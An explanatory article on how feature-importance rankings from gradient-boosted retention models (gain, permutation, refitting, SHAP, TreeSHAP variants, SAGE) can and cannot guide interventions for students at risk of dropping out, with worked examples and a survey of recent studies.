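# When can feature-importance rankings from gradient-boosted trees guide interventions? The case of student retention

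## What does a retention model predict, and what is it used for?

Student retention is the continued enrolment of students at the college or university where they began. Dropout is when a student leaves before finishing. Many colleges and schools now train retention models, which estimate from an institution's records how likely each student is to leave. One common type, gradient-boosted decision trees, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Software can rank the model's features (its recorded inputs, such as first-term grade average or number of logins) by how much the model relies on each. Staff and researchers often read this feature-importance ranking as a list of things to fix. How far that reading is justified depends first on what the model predicts and how people use the prediction.

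### What counts as leaving

A model learns from past students whose outcomes the institution already knows, so someone has to define "stayed" and "left" with a rule, called the label. Defining "enrolled next autumn" takes several pages in the National Student Clearinghouse's *Persistence and Retention Report* (2026). The Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit that collects enrolment records from registrars, counts students as retained if they are at the same institution in the autumn of their second year, and as persisted if they are at any institution. Students who finish a certificate at the same institution before then also count as retained, although they may have left. Autumn terms are those that begin between 15 August and 31 October, and two further date rules cover terms with unusual calendars. Earlier reports excluded some valid entrants because of an error in the date rules. Correcting it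 in 2026 raised the student count by 5.5 percent on average and lowered the second-autumn rates by about half a percentage point.

The choice between "same institution" and "any institution" matters far more. Of the roughly 2.62 million students who entered US colleges in autumn 2024, 69.1 percent were still at their starting institution a year later and another 8.0 percent had transferred, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Black and Hispanic College Freshmen Return for Their Second Year* (2026). If the label is "no longer enrolled here", roughly a quarter of the leavers are students who transferred. A student who moves to a university closer to home gets the same label as one who leaves after failing chemistry, but they probably need very different things from an adviser, and the first may not need any help.

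Other institutions predict other outcomes. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) describes a university system that estimates the probability of completing a whole qualification. Cohausz (2022), in *When Probabilities Are Not Enough*, predicted who would drop a single first-year computer science course at the University of Mannheim. *Deep Learning for School Dropout Detection* (2025) uses a label with three values: enrolled, dropout and graduate. A feature that matters a lot for one of these outcomes may matter little for another, so readers need to know which outcome a model predicts to interpret its ranking.

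### From a record to an adviser's list

The inputs are mostly data the institution already collects. Susnjak and colleagues list activity in the learning management system (the website where courses post material and collect assignments), enrolment records, assessment histories and demographic information. For the Mannheim course, Cohausz's data covered 1,738 registrations, with seven demographic features and 160 more on school results, earlier courses and courses taken in parallel. Student $i$ has a list of feature values $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and training means finding a function $f$ for which $f(x_i)$ is close to $y_i$, including for students who were not in the training data.

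For a yes-or-no label, the model outputs a risk score, the predicted probability that the student will leave. An early warning system shows staff these scores so that they can act sooner. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) gives a simple invented example for first-year courses. Each week the system combines four signs of trouble (no login for seven days, two missing assignments, attendance below 75 percent, a course average below 70 percent) into a score from 0 to 100. Any student who scores 60 or above appears on an adviser's dashboard, and the adviser should send a message within 48 hours. A trained model would replace the hand-made score without changing the rest of the routine.

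Georgia State University checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against roughly 800 risk factors (*From Precision Medicine to Precision Education*, 2026), and the university reports that the alerts have prompted more than 250,000 adviser meetings. At the university that Susnjak and colleagues studied, the support team receives a new probability for each student daily and uses it as one of its main inputs when deciding whom to contact. Some systems show staff a category instead of the number. In the Wisconsin school system that Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), counsellors work mainly from the labels low, moderate and high.

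The people who act on a score often had no part in making it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with a public college in Ontario, Canada, reports that colleges usually get these systems from a vendor. The vendor chooses the features, defines the outcome and decides what the model optimises, and the contract generally bars the college from inspecting the system. At the college studied, even the data scientists had a limited view of the platform's automated steps and could not adjust the algorithm it selected. An adviser may therefore receive a list of students and have to work out for herself what to say to them.

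### How gradient boosting works

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether a student's grade average is below 2.6 and, if so, whether the student logs in fewer than three times a week. Each path ends in a leaf, and every student in a leaf gets the same prediction. To grow a tree, software tries the possible cuts on each feature, keeps the one that makes the outcomes within each group most alike, and then repeats the search inside the groups. A very deep tree fits the quirks of its training students, while a shallow one is too crude to predict much. Boosting addresses this by adding up the predictions of many shallow trees. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2001 paper by the statistician Jerome Friedman.

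The procedure, in its simplest form, runs as follows.

1. Give every student the same starting prediction $F_0$, the share of past students who left.
2. Compute each student's residual, the actual outcome minus the current prediction: $r_i = y_i - F_{m-1}(x_i)$.
3. Fit a small tree $h_m$ to the residuals, so that each leaf holds the average residual of its students.
4. Add a fraction $\nu$ of the tree's output to the prediction. This fraction is the learning rate.
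5. Go back to step 2, and stop when further trees no longer improve predictions for students held out of the training.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one update formula:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x)$$

This example has five invented students, two of whom left (label 1). The starting prediction is 2/5 = 0.40. The learning rate is 0.3, and each tree makes only one split.

| Student | Grade average | Logins a week | Left? | Start | Residual | Tree output | New prediction |
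|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.27 | 0.48 |
| Ben | 1.8 | 9 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.27 | 0.48 |
| Cara | 2.2 | 6 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.27 | 0.48 |
| Dev | 3.0 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.28 |
| Eli | 3.6 | 5 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.28 |

The best cut is a grade average of 2.6. It leaves a total squared error of 0.67 within the two groups, while the next-best cut, which separates Ana from the rest, leaves 0.75. The residuals in the low-grade leaf are 0.60, −0.40 and 0.60, which average 0.27, so the new prediction there is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.48. The prediction in the other leaf is 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.28.

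Ben stayed, but his score went up because on grades alone he looks like Ana and Cara. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors, or residuals, which are 0.52 for Ana and Cara, −0.48 for Ben, and −0.28 for Dev and Eli. This time the best cut separates Ana from the others, and her score rises to 0.64. Two cuts fit equally well, "grade average below 1.6" and "fewer than 2.5 logins a week", because each picks out only Ana. The software breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule, and the feature it uses is credited with the improvement in fit.

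Unlike this sketch, real classifiers usually add up trees on the scale of log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and convert the total into a probability at the end, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. With the usual leaf formula for that scale, the same first round gives 0.48 and 0.29, almost the same scores as in the sketch. A real model runs hundreds of rounds, often with deeper trees, and people want feature-importance rankings because nobody can follow that many trees by eye.

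Gradient-boosted trees suit student records, which form a table with one row per student, a mix of numbers and categories, many missing entries and a few extreme values. A cut depends only on the order of the values, so one student with 4,000 logins does not distort it, and the common implementations (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) have built-in ways to handle categories and missing entries. Jiang and colleagues found boosted trees much faster than neural networks, and the datasets on which boosted trees performed best had more skewed features than the others. But no method was the overall winner. Across 1,815 datasets, boosted trees performed best on 31.6 percent, neural networks trained in the ordinary way on 33.9 percent, and TabPFN on 34.5 percent. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables that can predict on a new table without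 further training.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) includes a public student dropout dataset in its benchmark. Models were scored by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. After tuning, XGBoost scored 0.545, and LightGBM and CatBoost both scored 0.543. A linear model scored 0.571, a random forest (many trees grown independently and averaged) 0.576, and a version of TabPFN 0.529. The boosted trees did better than the older methods by a modest margin.

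Foundation models have since moved further ahead. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they led the public TabArena leaderboard, above tuned tree ensembles. *Beyond IID* (2026) still found trees and conventional neural networks stronger on tables of more than 100,000 rows and on predictions for groups absent from the training data, such as a new school. A later release, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), narrows both gaps. For a college with a few thousand students, accuracy is no longer much of a reason to prefer boosted trees. The stronger reasons are probably that they are quick to train and that many institutions already have them.

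*Beyond IID* also warns that testing a model on a random sample from the same years as its training data can make it look better than it will be in use. This applies to any retention model, because it learns from past cohorts and then scores the next one. A fair test therefore uses later students.

### Who will leave, why, and what would help

A risk score shows which students are likely to leave but, as Cohausz points out, not why. Cohausz gives the example of an imaginary student, Bob, who a model predicts will drop a course. Bob can't tell from the probability whether he should avoid the course or whether he could change something.

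Cohausz distinguishes between explaining why a model made its prediction and explaining why things happen as they do in the world. Suppose Bob is taking three other courses alongside the one he may drop. Two of them overlap with that course and build skills he needs for it, while the third is unrelated. All three add to his workload, and a heavy workload makes dropping out much more likely. An explanation of the model would probably list all three courses as raising Bob's risk, which describes the model fairly. Removing one of the two useful courses might even change the prediction to "will finish". The better advice is to give up the unrelated course, but recognizing this requires knowing about skills and workload, neither of which appears in the data.

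A college can know why a student is likely to leave and still not know what would help. If the reason is a parent's illness, the college cannot change that, but it can postpone an exam. A college may also be right that poor school mathematics causes failure, yet offer a remedial course that does no good.

What would help is a question about treatment effects. A treatment here is any action, such as a phone call, a grant or a tutor. Picture two outcomes for student $i$: $Y_i(1)$, whether the student is enrolled next autumn if a tutor is provided, and $Y_i(0)$, whether the same student is enrolled without one. The treatment effect is the difference:

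$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

The college sees each student's outcome either with the tutor or without, never both, so it cannot determine $\tau_i$ from a student's record, however detailed. Researchers instead estimate average effects over groups, and for that they need students without the tutor who are comparable to those with one. An ordinary retention model estimates how often students with a given record left in the past, under whatever help they were getting, and does not make this comparison.

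The students most likely to leave may not be the ones an intervention would help most. Suppose one student has a 90 percent chance of leaving without a tutor and an 88 percent chance with one, while another has a 40 percent chance without a tutor and a 20 percent chance with one. A list sorted by risk would put the first student on top. But tutoring ten students like the first would prevent an average of 0.2 departures, while tutoring ten like the second would prevent two. In practice, the students at highest risk may well benefit the most, but risk scores alone are not enough to determine whether they do.

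Four terms describe how a feature can predict dropout without being useful to change. A confounder influences both a feature and the outcome. For example, long hours in a paid job leave a student less time to log in and also make quitting more likely, so few logins are associated with dropout even if logging in has no effect on it. A mediator is a step on the causal path between a feature and the outcome. Attendance improves exam marks, and better marks keep students enrolled, so marks mediate the effect of attendance. A collider is a variable that two others influence, and holding it fixed can create a false association between them. If a college refers students to an adviser for bad marks or money trouble, most referred students with good marks will have money trouble, even if marks and money trouble are unrelated in the college as a whole. A proxy predicts the outcome because it stands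 in for something unmeasured, as a postcode may for family income.

Susnjak and colleagues, citing earlier work by Weidlich and others, point out that more data does not remove confounding or collider bias from studies of student data. With a million records of students who rarely log in and work long hours, a college will be able to estimate the association between logins and retention very precisely, but it still won't know whether to send login reminders.

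Confusing these questions can harm students. If a student works nights and the college sends him reminders to log in, it is addressing a problem he does not have, and the term passes without the help he needs. The score can also harm a student who needs no help. McConvey and colleagues describe two composite students based on fieldwork at the Ontario college. One is nineteen and the first in her family to attend college. She is managing well, but the model flags her, largely because of her postcode, her funding source and her family's education, none of which she can change. The flag uses up one of the adviser's few appointments, and to her it suggests that the college thinks she does not belong there.

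The other is an international student in his first semester who is struggling with coursework in his third language. Most past international students finished, so the model rates him low-risk and he doesn't appear on any list. His adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the winter term.

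## How is an importance ranking computed from boosted trees?

Several formulas are used to score features for an importance ranking, and they measure two different things. Some measure how much less accurately the model predicts what students did once the software removes a feature's information. Others measure how far a feature shifts the risk scores, whether or not the shifts make the scores more accurate. If a model relies heavily on a feature that no longer helps predict what students do, that feature will rank high by shift in risk scores and low by loss of accuracy.

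### Gain and split count

The simplest scores are by-products of training. Each cut in a tree reduces the model's error on the training students, and a feature's gain is the total reduction from all the cuts that use it:

$$\text{Gain}_j = \sum_{s \in C_j} \left[ L(\text{parent}_s) - L(\text{left}_s) - L(\text{right}_s) \right]$$

Here $C_j$ is the set of cuts on feature $j$ across all the trees, and $L$ is the total error (the loss) among the students in a group. Split count, a cruder measure, is the number of cuts in $C_j$.

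In the earlier example with five students, the first cut on grade average lowered the total squared error from 1.20 to 0.67, a gain of 0.53. In the second tree, cuts on grade average and logins tie, each with a gain of 0.34. If the software breaks the tie in favour of grade average, that feature's total gain is 0.87 and the total for logins is 0. Otherwise, grade average has 0.53 and logins have 0.34. The predictions for the five students are the same either way.

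Gain also depends on the order of the cuts within a tree. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small trees that predict a disease risk from fever and cough. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so it outputs 90 for both symptoms and 10 for a cough alone. Model B clearly relies on cough more. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common and the recorded outcomes match the predictions exactly, the gains are as follows.

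| | Mean squared error before any cut | First cut | Second level of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,200 | Fever, gain 400 | Cough, gain 800 |
| Model B | 1,425 | Cough, gain 625 | Fever, gain 800 |

Cough's gain falls from 800 to 625 and fever overtakes it, even though the model now depends on cough more. This happens because most of the risk comes from having both symptoms, and gain credits that joint effect to whichever feature the tree splits on last. Split count fails in the same way, with cough dropping from two splits to one.

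Lundberg and Lee (2017) published an earlier version of the example in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, where they noted that XGBoost, scikit-learn and the R package gbm all based their importance scores on gain by default. So a published ranking that doesn't name its measure may well be a gain ranking.

Another weakness of gain is that it is computed from the training data. A flexible model partly memorises its training students, so some cuts reduce the error only by fitting chance patterns. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration that noise can look important when scores are computed on training data. It advises using data held out from training, which is possible for all the measures below but not for gain.

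### Shuffling a feature, or leaving it out

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, needs only a trained model and a set of held-out students. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one column so that each student gets another student's value, and measures the error again. The score is the increase:

$$\text{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X)\right)\right]$$

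Here $Y$ is the outcome, $\tilde{X}_j$ is the shuffled feature, and $X_{-j}$ denotes the other features, which are not shuffled. Because shuffling is random, analysts repeat it and average the results.

Shuffling a column breaks its link with the other features as well as with the outcome. It can produce a student who has completed no credits and has a grade average of 3.9. The training data included no one like this, so the model's prediction is a guess, and the importance score partly depends on such guesses.

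Ewald and colleagues give an extreme counterexample. Let $X_1$ and the outcome $Y$ be independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, so that neither feature contains any information about $Y$. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$.

1. On real data the two features cancel, so the model always predicts 0. Its expected squared error is the variance of $Y$, which is 1.
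2. After shuffling, $\tilde{X}_1$ is independent of $X_2$, and the prediction $\tilde{X}_1 - X_2$ has variance 2.
3. The expected squared error is now 1 + 2 = 3, so the permutation importance of $X_1$ is 3 − 1 = 2.

A useless feature thus gets a score twice the model's original error. This model is contrived, but Ewald and colleagues found a weaker form of it in a simulation. They trained a linear model on data that included two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome, and the fitted formula contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. Permutation importance marked both features as relevant.

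Conditional permutation importance uses the same formula but replaces each value with one that is plausible given the student's other features. A student's grade average, for example, is replaced with one that fits the rest of his record, rather than with any student's. The score then measures what the feature adds to the other features. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) simulate the difference in *xplainfi*, an R package for importance scores. The outcome is $2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise, and $x_2$, which is not used to generate the outcome, has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Ordinary permutation of a random forest's inputs gave $x_1$ a score of 6.67 and $x_3$ a score of 1.82. A conditional method gave them scores of 3.06 and 1.87. The score of $x_1$ fell from more than three times that of $x_3$ to about 1.6 times, because $x_2$ carries much of the same information as $x_1$.

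This requires modelling how the features depend on one another in order to draw plausible values. The fastest method in the package assumes numeric features with bell-shaped distributions, but student records also contain categorical features such as programme and funding source. The package has slower samplers that can handle both types.

The remaining way to remove a feature is to train again without it. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

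$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X)\right)\right]$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$. This score is easy to interpret, since it is the accuracy a college would lose if it stopped collecting the feature. It avoids impossible students, but it requires another round of training for every feature, which for the Mannheim course data would mean 167 more models. It can also mislead a reader who forgets about substitutes. If two columns record almost the same thing, removing either one costs nothing and both score near zero, even if the model would be poor without the pair. Burk and colleagues handle this by letting the analyst remove a group of features together.

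### SHAP values

SHAP explains one student's prediction at a time. It takes the difference between that prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features, using a rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players.

Take an invented college whose model uses two yes-or-no features, low grades and few completed credits. The four combinations are equally common, and the model predicts these risks of leaving:

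| | Few credits | Enough credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low grades | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Adequate grades | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Write $v(S)$ for the average prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are available. For a student with both problems, with $G$ for grades and $C$ for credits:

$$v(\varnothing) = \frac{0.7+0.3+0.2+0.0}{4} = 0.30 \qquad v(\{G\}) = \frac{0.7+0.3}{2} = 0.50$$

$$v(\{C\}) = \frac{0.7+0.2}{2} = 0.45 \qquad v(\{G,C\}) = 0.70$$

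The student's risk is 0.40 above average, and how much of this comes from grades depends on which feature enters first. If grades enter first, they raise the prediction from 0.30 to 0.50, and credits then raise it to 0.70, so each contributes 0.20. If credits enter first, they contribute 0.15 and grades contribute 0.25. The SHAP value is the average over the possible orders:

$$\phi_G = \frac{0.20 + 0.25}{2} = 0.225 \qquad \phi_C = \frac{0.20 + 0.15}{2} = 0.175$$

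The two values add up to 0.40, as they must. With $M$ features there are $M!$ possible orders, and the average becomes

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{\text{orders } \pi} \Big( v(B_\pi \text{ and } i) - v(B_\pi) \Big)$$

where $B_\pi$ is the set of features that enter before feature $i$ in the order $\pi$.

To get from local explanations to a ranking, the software repeats the calculation for every student, drops the minus signs and averages:

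| Student | Predicted risk | SHAP value, grades | SHAP value, credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 0.7 | +0.225 | +0.175 |
| Low grades only | 0.3 | +0.175 | −0.175 |
| Few credits only | 0.2 | −0.225 | +0.125 |
| Neither | 0.0 | −0.175 | −0.125 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.200 | 0.150 |

Grades rank first. The student whose only problem is low grades has exactly the average risk because her two values cancel, but her grades add as much to the ranking as those of the student with neither problem.

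This calculation does not use the outcomes, so the table would be the same even if the model were wrong about every student. For this reason, Burk and colleagues treat mean absolute SHAP as a measure on the prediction scale, separate from measures based on loss. In real boosted classifiers, SHAP values usually add up on the log-odds scale, so a mean of 0.2 does not normally mean 20 percentage points of risk.

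The ranking also doesn't show which way a feature moves the predicted risk. A reader can guess the direction for grades, but for age or the number of courses taken, a bar of length 0.15 could mean that high values raise the risk, that low values do, or that it depends on the student. Permutation and refitting scores have the same limitation, because they measure only how much accuracy the model loses when the feature is shuffled or removed.

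Lundberg and colleagues recommend a summary plot, which shows one dot per person for each feature, placed by SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. In their plot of a model of 20-year mortality, blood pressure had a large influence on the prediction only for the minority of people whose blood pressure was high. A bar chart of average influence would not distinguish this from a small influence on everyone. The summary plot still shows only how each feature moves the model's output.

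SHAP has one clear advantage over gain, called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature has more influence on its output, the feature's SHAP value never goes down. In the fever and cough example, the mean absolute SHAP value for cough rises from 20 to 25 while fever stays at 20. Permutation importance also ranks cough first in model B.

### Two versions of TreeSHAP

The formula needs $v(S)$ for every subset of the features, and 20 features already have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of the trees to track all the subsets at once. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features. Its two versions differ in how they handle the features outside $S$ when computing $v(S)$.

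The interventional version fills in the missing features with values from a background sample of other students and averages the resulting predictions. The path-dependent version needs no background sample. It follows the student's own branch when a tree splits on an available feature. When the tree splits on a missing feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training students who went each way.

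When the features are unrelated, as in the invented college, both versions give the same answer. Suppose instead that grades and credits are correlated, so that 40 percent of students have both problems, 40 percent have neither, and 10 percent have each problem alone. The model's four predictions don't change, but the average risk becomes 0.33. For a student with both problems, the two versions now give different values of $v(\{G\})$.

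- The interventional version draws credits from the whole college, where half of the students have few: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50.
- The path-dependent version, in a tree that cuts on grades first, reaches the cut on credits inside the low-grade branch, where 80 percent have few: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

When only credits are available, the first cut in the same tree is on grades. That cut splits students evenly, so both versions give 0.45. The interventional SHAP values are 0.21 for grades and 0.16 for credits, and the path-dependent values are 0.27 and 0.10. If the tree had cut on credits first, the path-dependent values would be 0.135 for grades and 0.235 for credits. Both trees predict the same risk for every student, but the top feature in the path-dependent ranking changes from grades to credits.

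Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, constructed a case of this kind in which the two trees are also almost equally good choices for the training software. The path-dependent version ranked a different feature first for at least 27 percent of the data points.

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that the error of the path-dependent version, measured against the interventional target, did not shrink as the sample grew. They also compared path-dependent estimates of main effects and interactions with more exact ones on 96 benchmark datasets. In 33 of them, the importance of at least one leading component differed by more than 30 percent.

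The version an analyst gets may depend on the software. Liu and colleagues report that XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version, while Filom and colleagues found that the separate SHAP package for Python used the interventional one by default. The interventional version has a practical weakness too, because its accuracy depends on the background sample. Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether the results from, say, 100 background cases agree with those from 200.

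"Interventional" here means that the software changes the model's inputs. It replaces "few credits" with "enough credits" in a row of data and records the new output, without changing anything about the student. If the output falls from 0.7 to 0.3, that shows how the model responds to the new input. A college that helped the student complete more credits might see a larger fall in risk, a smaller one or none. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls the confusion of attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation. Researchers have also built causal versions of SHAP, but these need assumptions about which variables influence which.

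Another definition of $v(S)$, called the conditional value, averages only over students who share the available values, so a student with low grades gets the credits typical of students with low grades. Lundberg and colleagues designed the path-dependent version to estimate this value. For the student with both problems, however, the exact conditional method gives 0.195 for grades and 0.175 for credits, which neither tree produced. According to Sarpong and Commey, conditional and interventional values agree only when the features are independent.

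Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that neither interventional nor conditional Shapley values are satisfactory. Interventional values rest partly on predictions for students who could not exist, which is also a problem with shuffling. Conditional values can give a share to a feature the model never uses, because it is correlated with one the model does use.

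They also change when someone adds a redundant column. If the first invented college, where grades and credits are unrelated, listed "few credits" twice under different names, each copy would get 0.083 for the student with both problems, compared with 0.175 for the single column. Grades would rise from 0.225 to 0.233. Which of the two to use depends on whether the analyst wants to describe the model or the data it learned from.

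### SAGE, and the measures side by side

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies Shapley's rule to accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed it in 2020. The formula for dividing the total is the same as for SHAP, but $v(S)$ is now the reduction in loss when the model has the features in $S$, compared with giving every student the same average prediction:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f_\varnothing)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f_S(X_S)\right)\right]$$

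The scores add up to the model's total improvement over that baseline. Like SHAP, SAGE has a marginal version, which fills in missing features without regard to the others, and a conditional one.

The conditional version can give a useless feature a non-zero score. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated an outcome that depends on only one feature, then added a second feature correlated with it at 0.6. SAGE, estimated with gradient boosting, gave the second feature a clearly non-zero score. By the formula, the second feature alone explains 0.6² = 36 percent of what the first explains, but it adds nothing once the first is included. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives it a score of 18 percent of the total.

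The table compares the measures at the invented college, first with unrelated features and then with the 40-10-10-40 pattern. The scores are calculated with squared error as the accuracy metric, assuming that the predicted risks are correct. Each cell gives the score for grades, then the score for credits.

| Measure | Unrelated features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.085, 0.050 | 0.085, 0.050 |
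| Conditional permutation importance | 0.085, 0.050 | 0.054, 0.032 |
| Refitting without the feature | 0.043, 0.025 | 0.027, 0.016 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.041, 0.024 | 0.056, 0.044 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.200, 0.150 | 0.200, 0.150 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, path-dependent, grades cut first | 0.200, 0.150 | 0.245, 0.123 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, path-dependent, credits cut first | 0.200, 0.150 | 0.164, 0.210 |

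The SHAP rows are in units of predicted risk and the other rows are in units of squared error, so only their order and proportions can be compared. When the features become correlated, the refitting scores fall by more than a third because each feature can partly replace the other. The SAGE scores rise because each feature alone now carries some of the other's information. Both results are correct, since refitting and SAGE measure different things.

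Reyero Lobo and colleagues make the same point about house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry some of the same information. Someone who wants to know what each feature adds should discount this shared information, but someone who only wants useful predictors need not.

### What a score can establish

Researchers often want to learn how a feature is related to the outcome itself, not just to the model's predictions. The two main relations are unconditional and conditional association. A feature has an unconditional association with leaving if knowing it alone helps predict who leaves, and a conditional association if it helps when all the other features are already known.

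A feature can predict leaving on its own but add nothing to the other features. A second, slightly noisy record of a student's logins may do this when the model already has the exact record. A feature can also be useless on its own but improve predictions when combined with another. Suppose that students at a college with two campuses leave exactly when their home and their classes are on different campuses, and that all four combinations are equally common. Knowing only one of the two locations doesn't help predict who leaves, but knowing both predicts it perfectly.

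Ewald and colleagues worked out what one can prove from each measure of lost accuracy. In the table, a model is "best possible" if no other model could have a lower expected loss.

| Measure | What a non-zero score establishes | What a zero score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | An unconditional association, but only if the feature is independent of the others among students with the same outcome | No unconditional association, but only if the model is best possible for log loss and the feature is independent of the others, both overall and among students with the same outcome |
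| Conditional permutation importance | A conditional association, for any model | No conditional association, if the model is best possible for log loss |
| Refitting without the feature | A conditional association, if both models are best possible | No conditional association, if both models are best possible for log loss |
| SAGE, conditional | An association given some set of the other features, if the model is best possible | No association given any set of them, if the model is best possible for log loss |

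Ewald and colleagues could not offer a clear rule for marginal SAGE. Mean absolute SHAP is not in the table because it is calculated without the outcomes, so it cannot be used to draw conclusions about them without further assumptions about the model.

Student records rarely meet the condition for permutation importance, because grades, credits, attendance and logins are related to one another, even among the students who left. Independence across all students would not be enough. In the example with two campuses, home and class locations are independent of each other and neither alone is related to leaving, yet shuffling either one ruins the predictions.

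Conditional permutation importance has the most useful guarantee because it holds even for a mediocre model. In practice, the guarantee depends on drawing replacement values from the right distribution, which an analyst can only estimate, and on having enough held-out students to distinguish a small score from zero. The condition that a model be the best possible is harder to meet, and Ewald and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain of meeting it.

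All these results concern association. Ewald et al. and Burk et al. both state that importance does not imply a causal effect, even where a conditional association is certain.

The best measure depends on what the college wants to know. To find out whether a feature is related to leaving at all, Ewald and colleagues suggest testing the association between the two columns directly, without a model. To find out whether the feature improves prediction beyond the rest of the record, the college can use conditional permutation or refit the model without the feature, evaluating either method on held-out students. To describe how the current model produces its scores, a reasonable default is to use interventional SHAP values with a large enough background sample.

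Burk and colleagues distinguish explaining one trained model from explaining the training method. Explaining the method requires training repeatedly on different samples, because rankings can change between runs. Sarpong and Commey argue that every study should report the assumptions behind its attributions. For a retention model, these would include the importance measure, the data used to compute it, the TreeSHAP version and the background sample.

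## What do retention studies find at the top of their rankings, and what do they conclude?

In most published retention rankings, the top features describe how students are already doing: their grades, failed courses and passed credits. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 show this pattern but draw quite different conclusions from it.

Nucum (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Student Retention Prediction*, studied first-year engineering students at Tennessee Technological University and added features that language software extracted from advisers' notes. *A Modular and Explainable Machine Learning Pipeline for Student Dropout Prediction* (2025) used whole student records from a Moroccan institution, and *Enhancing Student Retention in Higher Education Institutions (HEIs)* (2026) used a public dataset from Portugal. Albugami et al. (2026), in *Predicting student dropout in Saudi Universities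 using machine learning and explainable AI*, surveyed current and former students online. Shaikhanova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Predictive Modeling for Educational Equity*, used the first two weeks of course activity at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, to predict who would fail.

In the table, AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen leaver above a randomly chosen stayer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of flagged students who later left or failed.

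| Study | Students | Data up to | Model explained | Performance | Leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikhanova and colleagues | 22,437 | Day 14 | LightGBM | AUC 0.789, precision 84% | First assessment score, activity on the course site |
| Nucum | 2,328 | First term | XGBoost | AUC 0.896, precision 59.6% | DFW rate, term grade average, pass rate, lowest grade |
| *Enhancing Student Retention in Higher Education Institutions (HEIs)* | 4,424 | End of second semester | Extra Trees | AUC 0.96, accuracy 87.4% | Courses passed in each semester, tuition fees up to date |
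| *A Modular and Explainable Machine Learning Pipeline for Student Dropout Prediction* | 17,883 | No fixed date | XGBoost | AUC 0.993 | End date of a registration hold, courses passed, overall grade average |
| Albugami et al. | 4,560 | No fixed date | Nearest neighbours | Accuracy 97.6% | Grade average, year of study, employment |

The DFW rate is, by convention, the share of a student's courses that end in a D, an F or a withdrawal. Shaikhanova and colleagues ranked the features with the model's built-in importance scores, and the other studies all used SHAP.

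Two of the explained models are not boosted trees: Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest, and a nearest-neighbours model, which labels each student from the most similar past students. But the type of model probably makes little difference to which features rank highest. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, did about as well as boosted trees in Tennessee (AUC 0.8965 against 0.8957) and at the Open University (0.783 against 0.789). *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) compared eight linear, tree-based and neural models, and all eight relied most on features that track students' participation over time.

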